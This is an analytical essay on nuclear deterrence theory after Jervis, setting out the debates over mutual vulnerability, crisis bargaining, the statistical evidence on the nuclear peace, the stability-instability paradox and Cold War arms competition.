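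The existing order should be easier to maintain because it is harder to make a state give something up than to deter it from taking something. The defender usually cares more about what it already has than the challenger does. The challenger also has to start the crisis, and even a small demand makes the defender wonder what the next one will be. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, noted that Jervis also drew on prospect theory, according to which people usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If this is true of governments, a defender will run greater risks to keep a province than a challenger will to take it.

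### The competition in risk-taking

If an all-out war would be suicidal, a threat to start one over a minor dispute is hard to believe. Jervis took his answer to this problem from Schelling, who argued that a state can take a step that creates some danger of a war neither side wants, instead of threatening to start one deliberately. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." The crisis then becomes a competition in risk-taking, in which each side raises the shared danger until one backs down.

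Schelling gave President Kennedy practical advice along these lines during the Berlin crisis of 1961. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have held it against a determined attack. According to Gavin, Schelling wrote in a memorandum that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should choose targets more for the message the strikes would send to Soviet leaders than for the value of destroying them. Kennedy's national security adviser recorded that the paper deeply impressed Kennedy. Gavin saw a serious problem with the plan, because Soviet leaders might mistake the strikes for the start of a general war and respond with everything they had.

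A short calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the competition should favor the defender and why the nuclear balance should matter so little. Suppose a dispute is worth V to a state, a nuclear war would cost it L, and standing firm wins the dispute unless war breaks out. If the probability of war is p, standing firm is better than backing down when

p < V / (V + L)

Suppose a war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side. A defender who values the disputed territory at 10 units will accept a risk of war of about 1%. A challenger who values it at 5 will accept only about 0.5%, and should back down first. Adding thousands of warheads to a force that can already destroy the enemy changes none of these numbers.

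A challenger that could reduce its own losses would accept more risk. If it could reduce its losses in the war from 1,000 to 900, the risk it would accept would rise only from 0.50% to 0.55%. If it could reduce them to 100, it would accept a risk of almost 5% and could outlast the defender. Jervis's prediction therefore holds as long as no state can save most of its society. The example also shows why he considered a real ability to protect society so dangerous.

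Risk is hard to control in practice. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. He remarked that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word." Jervis thought the fear of such accidents was a powerful reason for caution. He cited a study of deterrence failures by the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that challengers almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks of their actions. The danger of rapid escalation makes this harder to believe, but not impossible.

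The book also described how control could fail without anyone making a mistake. In the passages Krepon reproduced, Jervis argued that two rational governments could destroy each other piece by piece, each expecting that a little more pain would make the other give in. Their losses would make it harder to stop, because people hate to have suffered in vain and because a state usually damages its reputation more by fighting and losing than by never fighting.

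### Waltz's bolder version

Waltz credited Jervis with showing how weapons make states more or less secure, but he drew stronger conclusions. He argued that nuclear weapons remove one of the main causes of war, because a state that relies on deterrence no longer needs extra territory as a buffer. He also thought that technical progress mattered much less than before. In 1906 the British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete because its guns had greater range and power. A new missile does not make older missiles obsolete in this way, because missiles do not have to fight each other. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defense.

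According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical essay in The National Interest, he also believed that "not much is required to deter" and that a low probability of a highly destructive attack would be enough. He reasoned that because bombs are small, even a weak state could hide them and deliver them by truck. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace," and he expected their slow spread to more countries to do more good than harm.

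Jervis did not go that far. In his 1988 article, he wrote that a government that finds its situation intolerable may challenge the existing order even when its military prospects are bleak, partly because people in that position tend to persuade themselves that change is possible. He therefore did not expect relations among deeply dissatisfied countries to be as stable as those between the United States and the Soviet Union.

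Waltz's low standard also does not answer Wohlstetter's objection. Bombs hidden in trucks might well survive an attack, but survival is only one of Wohlstetter's six obstacles. Someone still has to be alive to give the order, and the order has to reach the people with the trucks. Waltz could reply that an attacker can never be sure the order won't get through. That uncertainty might deter a government that is content with the way things are, but Wohlstetter was worried about a government that thinks waiting is also dangerous.

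### Glaser's narrower version

In the symposium that Gavin introduced, Charles Glaser defended most of the theory but said it applies only when each state can destroy the other's society after absorbing a first strike. He thought North Korea might not be able to do this to the United States. When one state lacks this ability, arguments against missile defense and counterforce weapons need a separate analysis.

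Glaser expected rich and technically advanced states to be able to preserve mutual vulnerability because nuclear weapons are extremely destructive and, for such states, fairly cheap. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. Destroying a modern society requires hitting tens to a few hundred targets. If 200 arriving warheads are enough, an attacker facing 10,000 has to eliminate more than 98% of them to prevent that destruction. The defender can also add weapons, or divide them among silos, submarines and mobile launchers so that no single method of attack works against them all.

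Glaser was less certain about how long mutual vulnerability would last. Jervis had written that a shield against nuclear attack was impossible "in this century if not forever." Glaser pointed out that "in this century" and "forever" are very different claims. If effective defenses are never coming, states have little to compete over. If they might arrive in twenty years, each state has a reason to work on them now, and even a small chance that the other side will succeed could intensify the competition.

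The payoff example shows how small that chance might be. Suppose each state thinks building would work with probability q, so the first table applies with probability q and the second applies otherwise. With the original numbers, a state should build only if q is above 50%. But a payoff of 0 seems too mild for being disarmed by a nuclear rival. If that payoff is −20 instead, a state should build once q passes about 4.5% if its rival is building, but should hold until q reaches 50% if its rival is holding. Between those two figures, the states are in a Stag Hunt, and each will hold only if it is confident enough that the other will.

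Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who criticize the theory, argued that a state will try to break the stalemate if it can, as states always have when facing a military threat. Glaser replied that the state could instead protect its own forces without threatening its rival's. In the example, if protection works and lowers the state's payoff by half a point, the state gets 2.5 whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get by joining the race. He concluded that competition between equally capable states need not be intense, though it could still happen. He was willing to give up Jervis's prediction about arms racing, but he expected the predictions about peace, crises and bargaining to hold even when leaders were unsure how long their vulnerability would last.

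### Where Jervis saw the limits

Jervis raised several of the difficulties himself. The most serious was that great powers want to protect more than their own territory. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where it expected to lose a conventional war, so keeping the promise could require it to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union's secure second-strike capability made a threat to do so hard to believe. The threat also frightened the Soviet Union, because forces that could credibly punish an attack on Europe could also be used in an unprovoked attack. Jervis compared this with France's position after 1918. To protect its allies in Eastern Europe, France needed an army that could invade Germany, and no German government could be sure that France would use the army only for that purpose.

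In his reply to the symposium, Jervis wrote that if the nuclear balance is too unstable, war may start by accident, but if it is too stable, the promise to defend allies loses credibility. This is close to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that safety from all-out nuclear war can make smaller conflicts more likely. Jervis thought that some danger of losing control would always remain and would usually be enough to deter an attack on Europe. He therefore rejected escalation dominance, the pursuit of a military advantage at every level of violence. But under his alternative, a government would have to rely for its safety on a danger it cannot fully control. He later acknowledged that this was easy for theorists to recommend and seemed irresponsible to the people in charge.

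**Contests of resolve** could also bring back the security dilemma. When security depends on a reputation for standing firm, governments may start to treat the number of their missiles as a sign of will. A state that does not match its rival's buildup might then look weak even if its ability to retaliate is safe. Not everyone can have the strongest reputation, so the competition could continue indefinitely. Jervis thought it would be milder than the old arms races because states have many other ways to show resolve, and observers mostly ask whether a government will stand firm in a particular dispute. States are most likely to stand firm over what matters most to them, so both sides can be believed when they promise to defend themselves.

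Limited nuclear war threatened the argument more directly. James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary in the mid-1970s, wanted the ability to strike selected targets without starting an all-out war. If such strikes are possible, a state with more weapons could wear down its rival's forces. If the victim responded by destroying cities, it would lose its own, so it would need similar weapons to defend itself. The same weapons could help an aggressor, so submarines would no longer make it easy to tell an aggressor from a state defending itself.

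Jervis argued that a nuclear war can stay limited only if both sides keep to the limits, so a government will not start one unless it is quite confident that the other side will do so. The United States could therefore protect itself by explaining, patiently and consistently, that any nuclear war would get out of control. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear superiority, which helps in bargaining only if both sides think it does. If the weaker side makes clear that it sees no meaningful difference, the stronger side has no reason to expect it to back down.

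This reply works only if the other government believes it. Jervis thought it would be reasonable for the United States to prepare for a limited war while denying that such a war was possible, but a rival that discovered the preparations might doubt the denial. Schlesinger also had a good counterargument, that a few new options could hardly upset a balance as robust as his critics claimed. Thirty years later, in the symposium introduced by Gavin, Jervis admitted that he had not given this problem his full attention. One possible answer is that more weapons would not make an all-out war survivable, but they might persuade a leader that a smaller war would stay small.

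All of these difficulties depend partly on what leaders believe. If they think superiority matters, they will pay for it and bargain as though they had it, and their rivals will have to take this into account. Jervis's theory therefore both explained how states behave and advised how they should, and the advice was necessary only because American officials were not already following it. He later acknowledged that he had known this in 1989 but had not dwelt on it because it would have made his case against American policy less persuasive. He defended himself by distinguishing how leaders acted in disputes with each other, which he thought had mostly matched his predictions, from which weapons they chose to buy.

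## Has mutual vulnerability prevented war between nuclear-armed states?

At first sight, the record supports Jervis's predictions about how leaders would behave in disputes. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other during four decades of hostility. But people who say that nuclear weapons have kept the peace may mean that nuclear-armed states have not fought a nuclear war, that they have not fought a major conventional war, or that they fight less in general, including border skirmishes.

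The theory depends on the first two claims but not the third. If two mutually vulnerable states fought a nuclear war, or a conventional war on the scale of the First World War, Jervis's central claim would be wrong. Small clashes are compatible with the theory as long as both sides keep them small, although frequent crises would count against his prediction that crises would be rare.

The theory covers pairs of states that both have secure second-strike forces, but most of the evidence concerns nuclear-armed states in general, a larger and more varied group.

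### Counting wars

The usual statistical test compares pairs of states (dyads), with one observation per pair per year (a dyad-year). Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used this method and found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that war and lesser disputes both become more likely when only one has them. He also found that two nuclear-armed states take more risks in low-level disputes with each other.

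His results implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis with his data and code and, in a 2013 blog post, attributed the size of the effect to a computational error. Their article *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars. They were also not significantly more or less prone to low-level violence.

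The raw numbers show why the two studies could disagree so badly. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, took them from Rauchhaus's data:

| | Years with a war | Years without a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Both states have nuclear weapons** | 0 | 805 |
| **All other pairs** | 62 | 454,752 |

Nuclear-armed pairs fought no wars in 805 dyad-years, but war is so rare among the other pairs that their rate would produce only about 0.11 wars in the same number of dyad-years. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be about a nine in ten chance of seeing no wars. By the usual 95% standard, the record of the nuclear-armed pairs is also compatible with a true rate as high as one war every 270 dyad-years, which is 27 times the rate for the other pairs. The table is therefore consistent with either a strong deterrent effect or a strong effect in the opposite direction.

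A standard regression cannot give a finite estimate of the deterrent effect when one group has no wars, because a larger effect always fits the data slightly better than a smaller one. Statisticians call this separation. The usual remedy is to add prior information, but Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, warned that the most common version often adds too much. Beiser-McGrath showed that the results can be strange. In a simple comparison like this one, that version amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 dyad-years, more than four times the rate for other pairs, even though they never fought one.

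Counting one more war would have a similar effect. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. One war in 805 dyad-years is about nine times the rate for other pairs of states.

### Choosing the comparison

The other pairs are also a poor guide to what nuclear-armed rivals would have done without the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, pointed out that most of them are pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. They scored conflict from 0 to 6 by combining the level of hostility with the number of deaths. The 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons averaged 0.25, against 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons. But 25 of the 44 had no conflict, including allies such as Britain and France, while India and Pakistan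 averaged 3.54.

States often build nuclear weapons because they have a dangerous enemy, so in a simple comparison, fighting caused by an older rivalry can look like an effect of the weapons. Bell and Miller tried to correct for this by accounting for how much each pair of states had fought before both had the bomb. Once they did, they no longer found the extra low-level fighting that Rauchhaus had reported. That correction cannot account for every reason a government wanted the bomb in a particular year, such as a lost war or a new threat on the border.

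Results also vary with how researchers handle these problems. Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed states have more low-level disputes with non-nuclear states, apparently because their interests expand and bring them into conflict with new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzed their data using other methods to account for differences between pairs of states. It found that this result was fragile, but that other states were reliably less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and also found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, though nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

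These results give some statistical support to the idea that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on their owners, but none of them isolates the effect of a secure second-strike capability.

### Does the larger arsenal win?

Jervis also predicted that political outcomes would not closely follow the nuclear balance. Kroenig (2013) challenged this by examining which state gets its way in crises between nuclear-armed states. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses 52 crisis dyads and reports that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

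Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in their 2017 book on nuclear coercion. In *Standoffs*, they examined more than 200 cases in which one state explicitly threatened another to make it change its behavior, and they argue more broadly that nuclear weapons add little to such threats. Coercion often involves seizing something, such as territory or hostages, which nuclear weapons don't help a state do. Nuclear weapons can inflict terrible punishment, but threats to use them are hard to believe unless the threatening state's own survival is at stake. This is close to Jervis's view that nuclear weapons help defenders more than challengers.

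The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kroenig compared winners and losers within nuclear crises, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce any opponent, nuclear-armed or not. Both could be right if nuclear weapons are generally poor tools for coercion but having the larger arsenal still helps when two nuclear-armed states confront each other.

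Kroenig's finding is the one that threatens the theory, but it rests on little evidence. His 52 dyads come from about 20 crises, so many of them describe the same events. The United States often had the larger arsenal, but it was also richer and had stronger conventional forces in most parts of the world. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues kept all of Kroenig's coding decisions and recalculated only the uncertainty, and nuclear superiority was no longer significant at the 5% level. They tentatively found that a survivable arsenal mattered more than a larger one, as Jervis would have expected, but doubted that anyone can draw firm conclusions from so few crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which ones researchers include and how they code them.

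### The stability-instability paradox

The stability-instability paradox comes from a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. He suggested that a limited attack looks safer if both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war.

A short calculation shows when the paradox should appear. Suppose a limited attack would gain a state something worth V, cost it C in ordinary fighting, and carry a probability p of a nuclear war that would cost it L. Roughly speaking, the attack is worthwhile when

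V > C + pL

In an invented example, a state values what it would gain by attacking at 20 (V), expects to lose 15 in conventional fighting (C), and would lose a further 1,000 in a nuclear war (L). If the probability of nuclear escalation (p) is 1%, its expected loss is 25 and it holds back. If p falls to 0.4%, its expected loss is 19 and it attacks. Mutual vulnerability makes L very large, which discourages any fighting, but it may also reduce p because both governments are terrified of escalating. Snyder's paradox appears when the fall in p outweighs the rise in L. Jervis thought the remaining danger of losing control would usually prevent this.

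*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports Snyder with a formal model in which a state's incentive to strike first depends on its rival's ability to retaliate and on what each side expects the other to do. In the model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has a strong incentive to strike first. This implies that the survivable forces Wohlstetter and Jervis wanted would make conventional war easier to start.

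The paradox may work differently in South Asia. It usually assumes a low risk of nuclear war, but the political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that Pakistan benefits from a high one. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces and wants to change the status of Kashmir, which both countries claim. If India fears that a large counterattack could lead to nuclear war, Pakistan can support a limited attack and expect a limited response. In the calculation, p stays at 1%, but C falls from 15 to 5, so the expected loss from the attack is 15 and the attack is worthwhile.

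Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox with a method called synthetic control. To estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons, they built an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs of states whose conflicts had followed a similar pattern before 1990, when they considered Pakistan to have become a nuclear power. They then compared the real pair with the artificial one after that date, and did the same for China and India from 1988 and for North Korea and the United States from 2006. Only India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart.

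That result fits the paradox, but a rebellion had broken out in Indian Kashmir in 1989, and no mix of other countries can fully reproduce that rebellion. In one version of the paradox, a weaker, more determined state exploits the danger of nuclear war. Under that version, North Korea should have fought the United States more after getting the bomb, but it did not. However, the data ended in 2010, so they cover only a few years after North Korea got the bomb.

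The paradox may also appear in indirect conflicts. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier research missed these conflicts, and they find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to have them. The superpowers, for example, armed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. If nuclear weapons moved the fighting to other countries, the theory's first two claims still hold, but the people who lived in those countries were much worse off.

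### Three border conflicts

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, which runs along the border between the two countries, and killed about 30 border guards. Of the two, only the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. That summer Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and one of them asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. In October China's leaders left Beijing in fear of a surprise attack, and the two governments began border talks.

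This is a poor case for the paradox because there was no stable nuclear balance to make the ambush safe. Bailo and Goldsmith found that Sino-Soviet conflict rose after China got the bomb, but faded after two decades to about its level before 1949. The case doesn't support Waltz's claim that deterrence requires little either, since the Soviet Union's much stronger nuclear arsenal did not stop China from attacking. Fear of escalation probably helped end the crisis, but the fear was mostly on the Chinese side.

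In the 1999 Kargil War, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions on the Indian side. India drove them back over about two months of fighting but did not cross the line or open another front, although it had in 1965. Both countries had small, new nuclear arsenals that relied on aircraft and short- or medium-range missiles, and neither had a fully secure second-strike capability.

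Scholars disagree about why India held back. Kapur quoted India's army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support for their position. Sumit Ganguly replied that world opinion could hardly have restrained a government with an angry public and an election coming, and he inferred that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also thought nuclear caution was the best explanation. Ganguly admitted that he had no conclusive public statement as evidence, and Bailo and Goldsmith, who compared his argument with Kapur's, doubted that the available evidence could settle the matter. Even if Ganguly was right, nuclear weapons limited the war but did not prevent it.

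*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood 2026) places the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan in a series of wars and crises that began when the two countries became independent in 1947. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, including some in Punjab, the country's heartland. Over four days the two sides attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, and India hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on May 10.

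By then each country probably had more than 150 warheads. India had two submarines built to carry nuclear missiles, and Pakistan had mobile launchers but no such submarines. Either could probably have retaliated with some weapons after a first strike, but it is much less certain that either could still have destroyed the other's society after the worst attack its rival could launch. They were closer to mutual vulnerability than in 1999 but had not clearly reached it.

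India's responses had also become bolder. In 1999 it stayed on its own side of the line. In 2019 it bombed a target at Balakot. According to Porter in *The Nuclear Revolution*, this made India the first nuclear-armed state to use airpower on the undisputed territory of another. In 2025 it struck air bases. One explanation, based on Snyder's paradox, is that Indian leaders grew more confident that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war. Pressure from an angry public could also explain the trend, as could precise missiles and drones, which let a government strike without sending troops. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist writing in the symposium that Gavin introduced, concluded after the 2019 crisis that both countries were using deliberate escalation as a strategy. That is hard to reconcile with Jervis's expectation that neither side would press its advantages, though the fighting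 in 2025 still stopped far short of a full-scale war.

### Luck

Near misses suggest that the absence of nuclear war may owe much to luck. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts by people on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him down. The accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

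On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have ordered a launch himself, so a different report from him would not necessarily have led to war.

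The two incidents have different implications for the theory. On B-59, the danger came from a local commander who had lost contact with his government, and survivable weapons in Russia did not calm him. Petrov's reasoning depended on the Soviet ability to retaliate, since five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union and no sensible American government would have started a war with so few.

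Sixty years without a nuclear war also does not rule out a large yearly risk. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for sixty years would be about 55%. At 2% a year, it would still be about 30%. Avoiding one for that long would start to look remarkably lucky only if the risk were around 5% a year.

### The nuclear taboo and the satisfied powers

Tannenwald is best known for her work on the nuclear taboo, the idea that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable and not just dangerous. The taboo can explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean War or to rescue the French in Vietnam in 1954. Mutual vulnerability cannot explain this, because neither North Korea nor the Vietnamese could have retaliated in kind. Fear of Soviet retaliation against American allies may also have mattered, but it is a weaker explanation in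 Vietnam than in Europe.

However, the taboo is a poor explanation for the absence of major conventional war. If governments were sure that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons, they would have less reason to fear a conventional war with each other. Jervis's mechanism works only if they suspect that the taboo might fail. Porter thinks the taboo is already weakening, citing Russian threats during the war in Ukraine and signs that the American public does not strongly oppose nuclear use.

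The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the long peace, because the Second World War had been terrible enough to discourage another and both superpowers had come out of it broadly satisfied with what they held. Porter similarly suggests that the superpowers may never have had enough at stake to risk nuclear war, since they were far apart and generally respected each other's spheres of influence.

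Brodie's example of the 1930s is one answer to Mueller. Memory of the last war is a weak deterrent when a leader expects the next one to be short, with few losses, which is much harder to expect of a nuclear war. Berlin also does not easily fit the argument about low stakes, because the two sides' troops faced each other there and neither government thought it could back down. Gavin doubts that nuclear weapons simply kept the peace in Berlin. Without them, he argues, the United States would probably never have guaranteed a city it could not defend, and there might have been no crisis. Once the crisis began, the same weapons helped stop it from becoming a war.

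The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that fear of escalation prevented war. The United States had many times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and could have won a conventional battle in the Caribbean. Kennedy nevertheless promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, while Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Both men were afraid of losing control. But in 1962 the Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike, and American planners could hope to destroy most of its long-range weapons on the ground. Kennedy was cautious because a few might get through. The crisis is therefore better evidence for Waltz's belief that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter than for the view that deterrence requires full mutual vulnerability.

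## Why did the Cold War superpowers keep competing once both could retaliate?

By the 1970s the Soviet Union no longer had to rely on a few weapons surviving an American first strike. According to Jervis's theory, the nuclear competition should then have lost most of its purpose, but it continued for the rest of the Cold War. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, dated the technical basis for a lasting stalemate to the early or mid-1960s, but found that neither government ever became convinced the stalemate would last, and both kept looking for a way out of it.

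### Warheads, accuracy and war plans

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) lists yearly counts of the Soviet Union's land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs), taken from Soviet archives. Leaving out older types, the Soviet Union had 1,254 in 1970 and 1,397 in 1985, an increase of about a tenth. The number of warheads on them rose from about 1,250 to more than 6,000, because each missile carried one warhead in 1970 and most carried several by 1985. The United States had started adding multiple warheads earlier. By the mid-1970s it had finished putting MIRVs (warheads that share a missile but can hit separate targets) on its Minuteman III missiles and had about 2,200 warheads on ICBMs alone.

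Accuracy improved too. Engineers measure it by the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads land. That radius was 650 to 700 meters for the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs, roughly 350 to 430 meters for the versions that entered service in 1979, and 220 meters for the best missiles of 1988. Gains like these matter mainly for attacks on silos.

American policy was at least as hard to reconcile with the theory. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) showed that the United States invested heavily in weapons that could destroy hardened Soviet silos and, at times, in missile defenses and civil defense. It planned for a long nuclear war, with command posts and sensors that would keep working while commanders chose new targets. It also spent a decade negotiating with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced little more than very high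 ceilings on weapons, with the possible exception of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. If neither side could gain anything from more weapons, they should have easily agreed to stop buying them.

### Was it just bad policy?

Jervis, Waltz and Glaser knew that the superpowers had kept competing and did not think this refuted their theory. In a roundtable on Green's book, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that they had offered the theory as advice and fully conceded that Washington had not taken it. Waltz complained of "decades of fuzzy thinking in high places" about deterrence. Jervis insisted that "MAD is a fact, not a policy," meaning that planning for victory would not make a government's cities any safer.

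Supporters of the theory still had to explain why officials kept competing for so long against good advice. They argued that officials kept judging nuclear forces by the standards of earlier wars, as the White House did in 1972 when it wanted to come out of a nuclear war in better shape than the Soviet Union. They also blamed domestic politics, arguing that military services, which want large budgets, independence and offensive missions, joined with hawkish politicians to get weapons the country did not need. d'Ambruoso, who defends the theory against its recent critics, adds a psychological reason. When neither side can test its ideas in battle, officials fight their wars "exclusively in their heads." If the two sides are also about equally secure, much of the remaining competition is over symbols and ideas.

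Sagan gave an example of the military acting independently of civilian leaders. A 1974 presidential directive called for options that would spare Soviet cities at first, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s General Lee Butler and Franklin Miller, a Defense Department official, discovered that military planners had defined "city" so oddly that the attack would have destroyed all the cities on the list even if the president had ordered the planners to spare them.

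Green accepted the story but drew a different lesson from it. Civilians had wanted options for fighting a limited nuclear war, while the military was attached to a single all-out plan, and the military's position is closer to what one would expect from the theory. Green's argument is the stronger one on targeting. The planners defied the politicians by resisting a more competitive policy, whereas the domestic explanation requires them to have pushed for one.

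The military services may have had more influence over which weapons the country bought and agreed to limit. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), Glaser thought that Green underestimated the military's influence on arms control and that the steady civilian support for counterforce remained a puzzle. Green replied that he had read thousands of declassified documents from three administrations and repeatedly found civilian leaders making these decisions. Scholars who blamed the military-industrial complex had mostly assumed its influence without checking.

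Green also rejected the idea that advice cannot be tested against events. If the theory's advice was the only rational course, something irrational must have caused governments to depart from it, and historians can look for that cause. Green looked for it in the decisions of the 1970s and found that officials mostly had rational reasons for what they did.

### Green's delicate balance

The first reason is that both sides can believe they are defending the existing order, as in Berlin during the Cold War or Taiwan today. Jervis expected the defender to win a contest of resolve because it cares more about what it already has. In the earlier example of risk-taking, however, two states that each valued the disputed territory at 10 would both accept a risk of war of about 1%, and the theory gives no basis for predicting which would back down.

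A second difficulty is that a government can gain from underestimating its losses in a war. Suppose the challenger values the territory at only 5 and should therefore give way once the risk of war passes 0.5%. If it mistakenly believes that its weapons and shelters would cut its losses from 1,000 to 300, it will accept a risk of about 1.6% and outlast a defender who understands the danger. Each government therefore has to watch what the other believes, and may want to look more confident than it is.

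American officials did worry about Soviet beliefs. The Soviet Union had built deep shelters for thousands of party officials, and American intelligence judged in 1975 that Soviet leaders probably expected their civil defenses to preserve "a political and economic cadre." Green found that such evidence, together with doubts about whether bombers, silos and submarines would stay safe as technology changed, persuaded American officials that the balance was "delicate," a word he borrowed from Wohlstetter.

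Green also tried to explain the form the competition took, arguing that governments compete where their political systems give them an advantage. The United States was ahead in technology, but its leaders doubted that Congress would pay to match the Soviet Union missile for missile. They therefore used SALT to cap the number of missiles and left themselves free to improve the missiles they had. Defense Secretary Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder, even though arms control usually relies on verification. The pattern continued after Green's period. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), both superpowers appealed to "strategic stability" in the START negotiations of the 1980s, but the treaty they signed in 1991 followed the American understanding of the term and tipped the balance against the Soviet Union.

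Green thinks the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did. He argues that competing was still worthwhile because it could discourage the Soviet Union from starting crises, reassure allies, and push Soviet spending into less productive areas. Jasen Castillo, a former student of Glaser's, wrote in the roundtable that Mahnken introduced that he was half persuaded the United States could have avoided complete destruction in the late Cold War. But he added that studies of even limited nuclear attacks had forecast tens of millions of casualties on each side, and he doubted that such an advantage would help much in a crisis.

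Fiona Cunningham found a gap in this part of the argument. Her review for Talmadge and colleagues noted that Green does not dispute that the nuclear balance leaves the outcome of crises unchanged while the stalemate lasts. But the benefits he lists all depend on the other side taking a better arsenal seriously. If Soviet leaders had been certain that American improvements made no difference, they would have had little reason to respond. Green can reply that they were not certain and that the improvements did affect Soviet policy. But his archives are American, so they are much better evidence of Washington's aims than of its actual gains.

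Some of the gains also did not last. Castillo notes that the Nixon administration accepted the first SALT limits in 1972 knowing it led in MIRVs. Within a few years the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its own, larger missiles, and American officials feared that the agreement had favored the Soviets. Administrations also differed in how hard they competed. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, supported MIRVs and better accuracy but gave up more ambitious programs and came to favor arms control, much as Jervis would have wanted. Green concedes that his theory only partly explains McNamara.

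### A stalemate that can end

The most widely discussed challenge to the theory is *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They begin by asking, "If nuclear-armed countries are fundamentally secure from attack, why don't they act accordingly?" (quoted in a review by Providence, 2020). They answer that these countries are less secure than the theory implies.

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four recent books by critics of the theory, sets out their reasoning. A state has a dependable deterrent only if its forces could survive any disarming strike an enemy could conceivably launch, and that is hard to achieve. A smaller force may discourage an attack in peacetime, when nobody wants to take the chance. Once war starts, however, that force becomes the enemy's most urgent target, and the enemy may decide that striking it is less dangerous than leaving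 it alone. Lieber and Press think the Soviet Union was in this position in the 1950s. Its few weapons made an American attack less likely, but would have vastly increased the damage the Soviet Union suffered if war had come.

A state that achieves a secure force may not keep it. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are weakening the stalemate by making nuclear forces easier to destroy. This claim is about the present and depends on how a disarming strike would work. They also doubt that a secure force deters everything its owner fears. A country losing a conventional war might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the winner into stopping, as NATO planned to do if Soviet armies overran Western Europe. The winner could destroy the loser's cities in reply, but it would have to accept the loss of its own.

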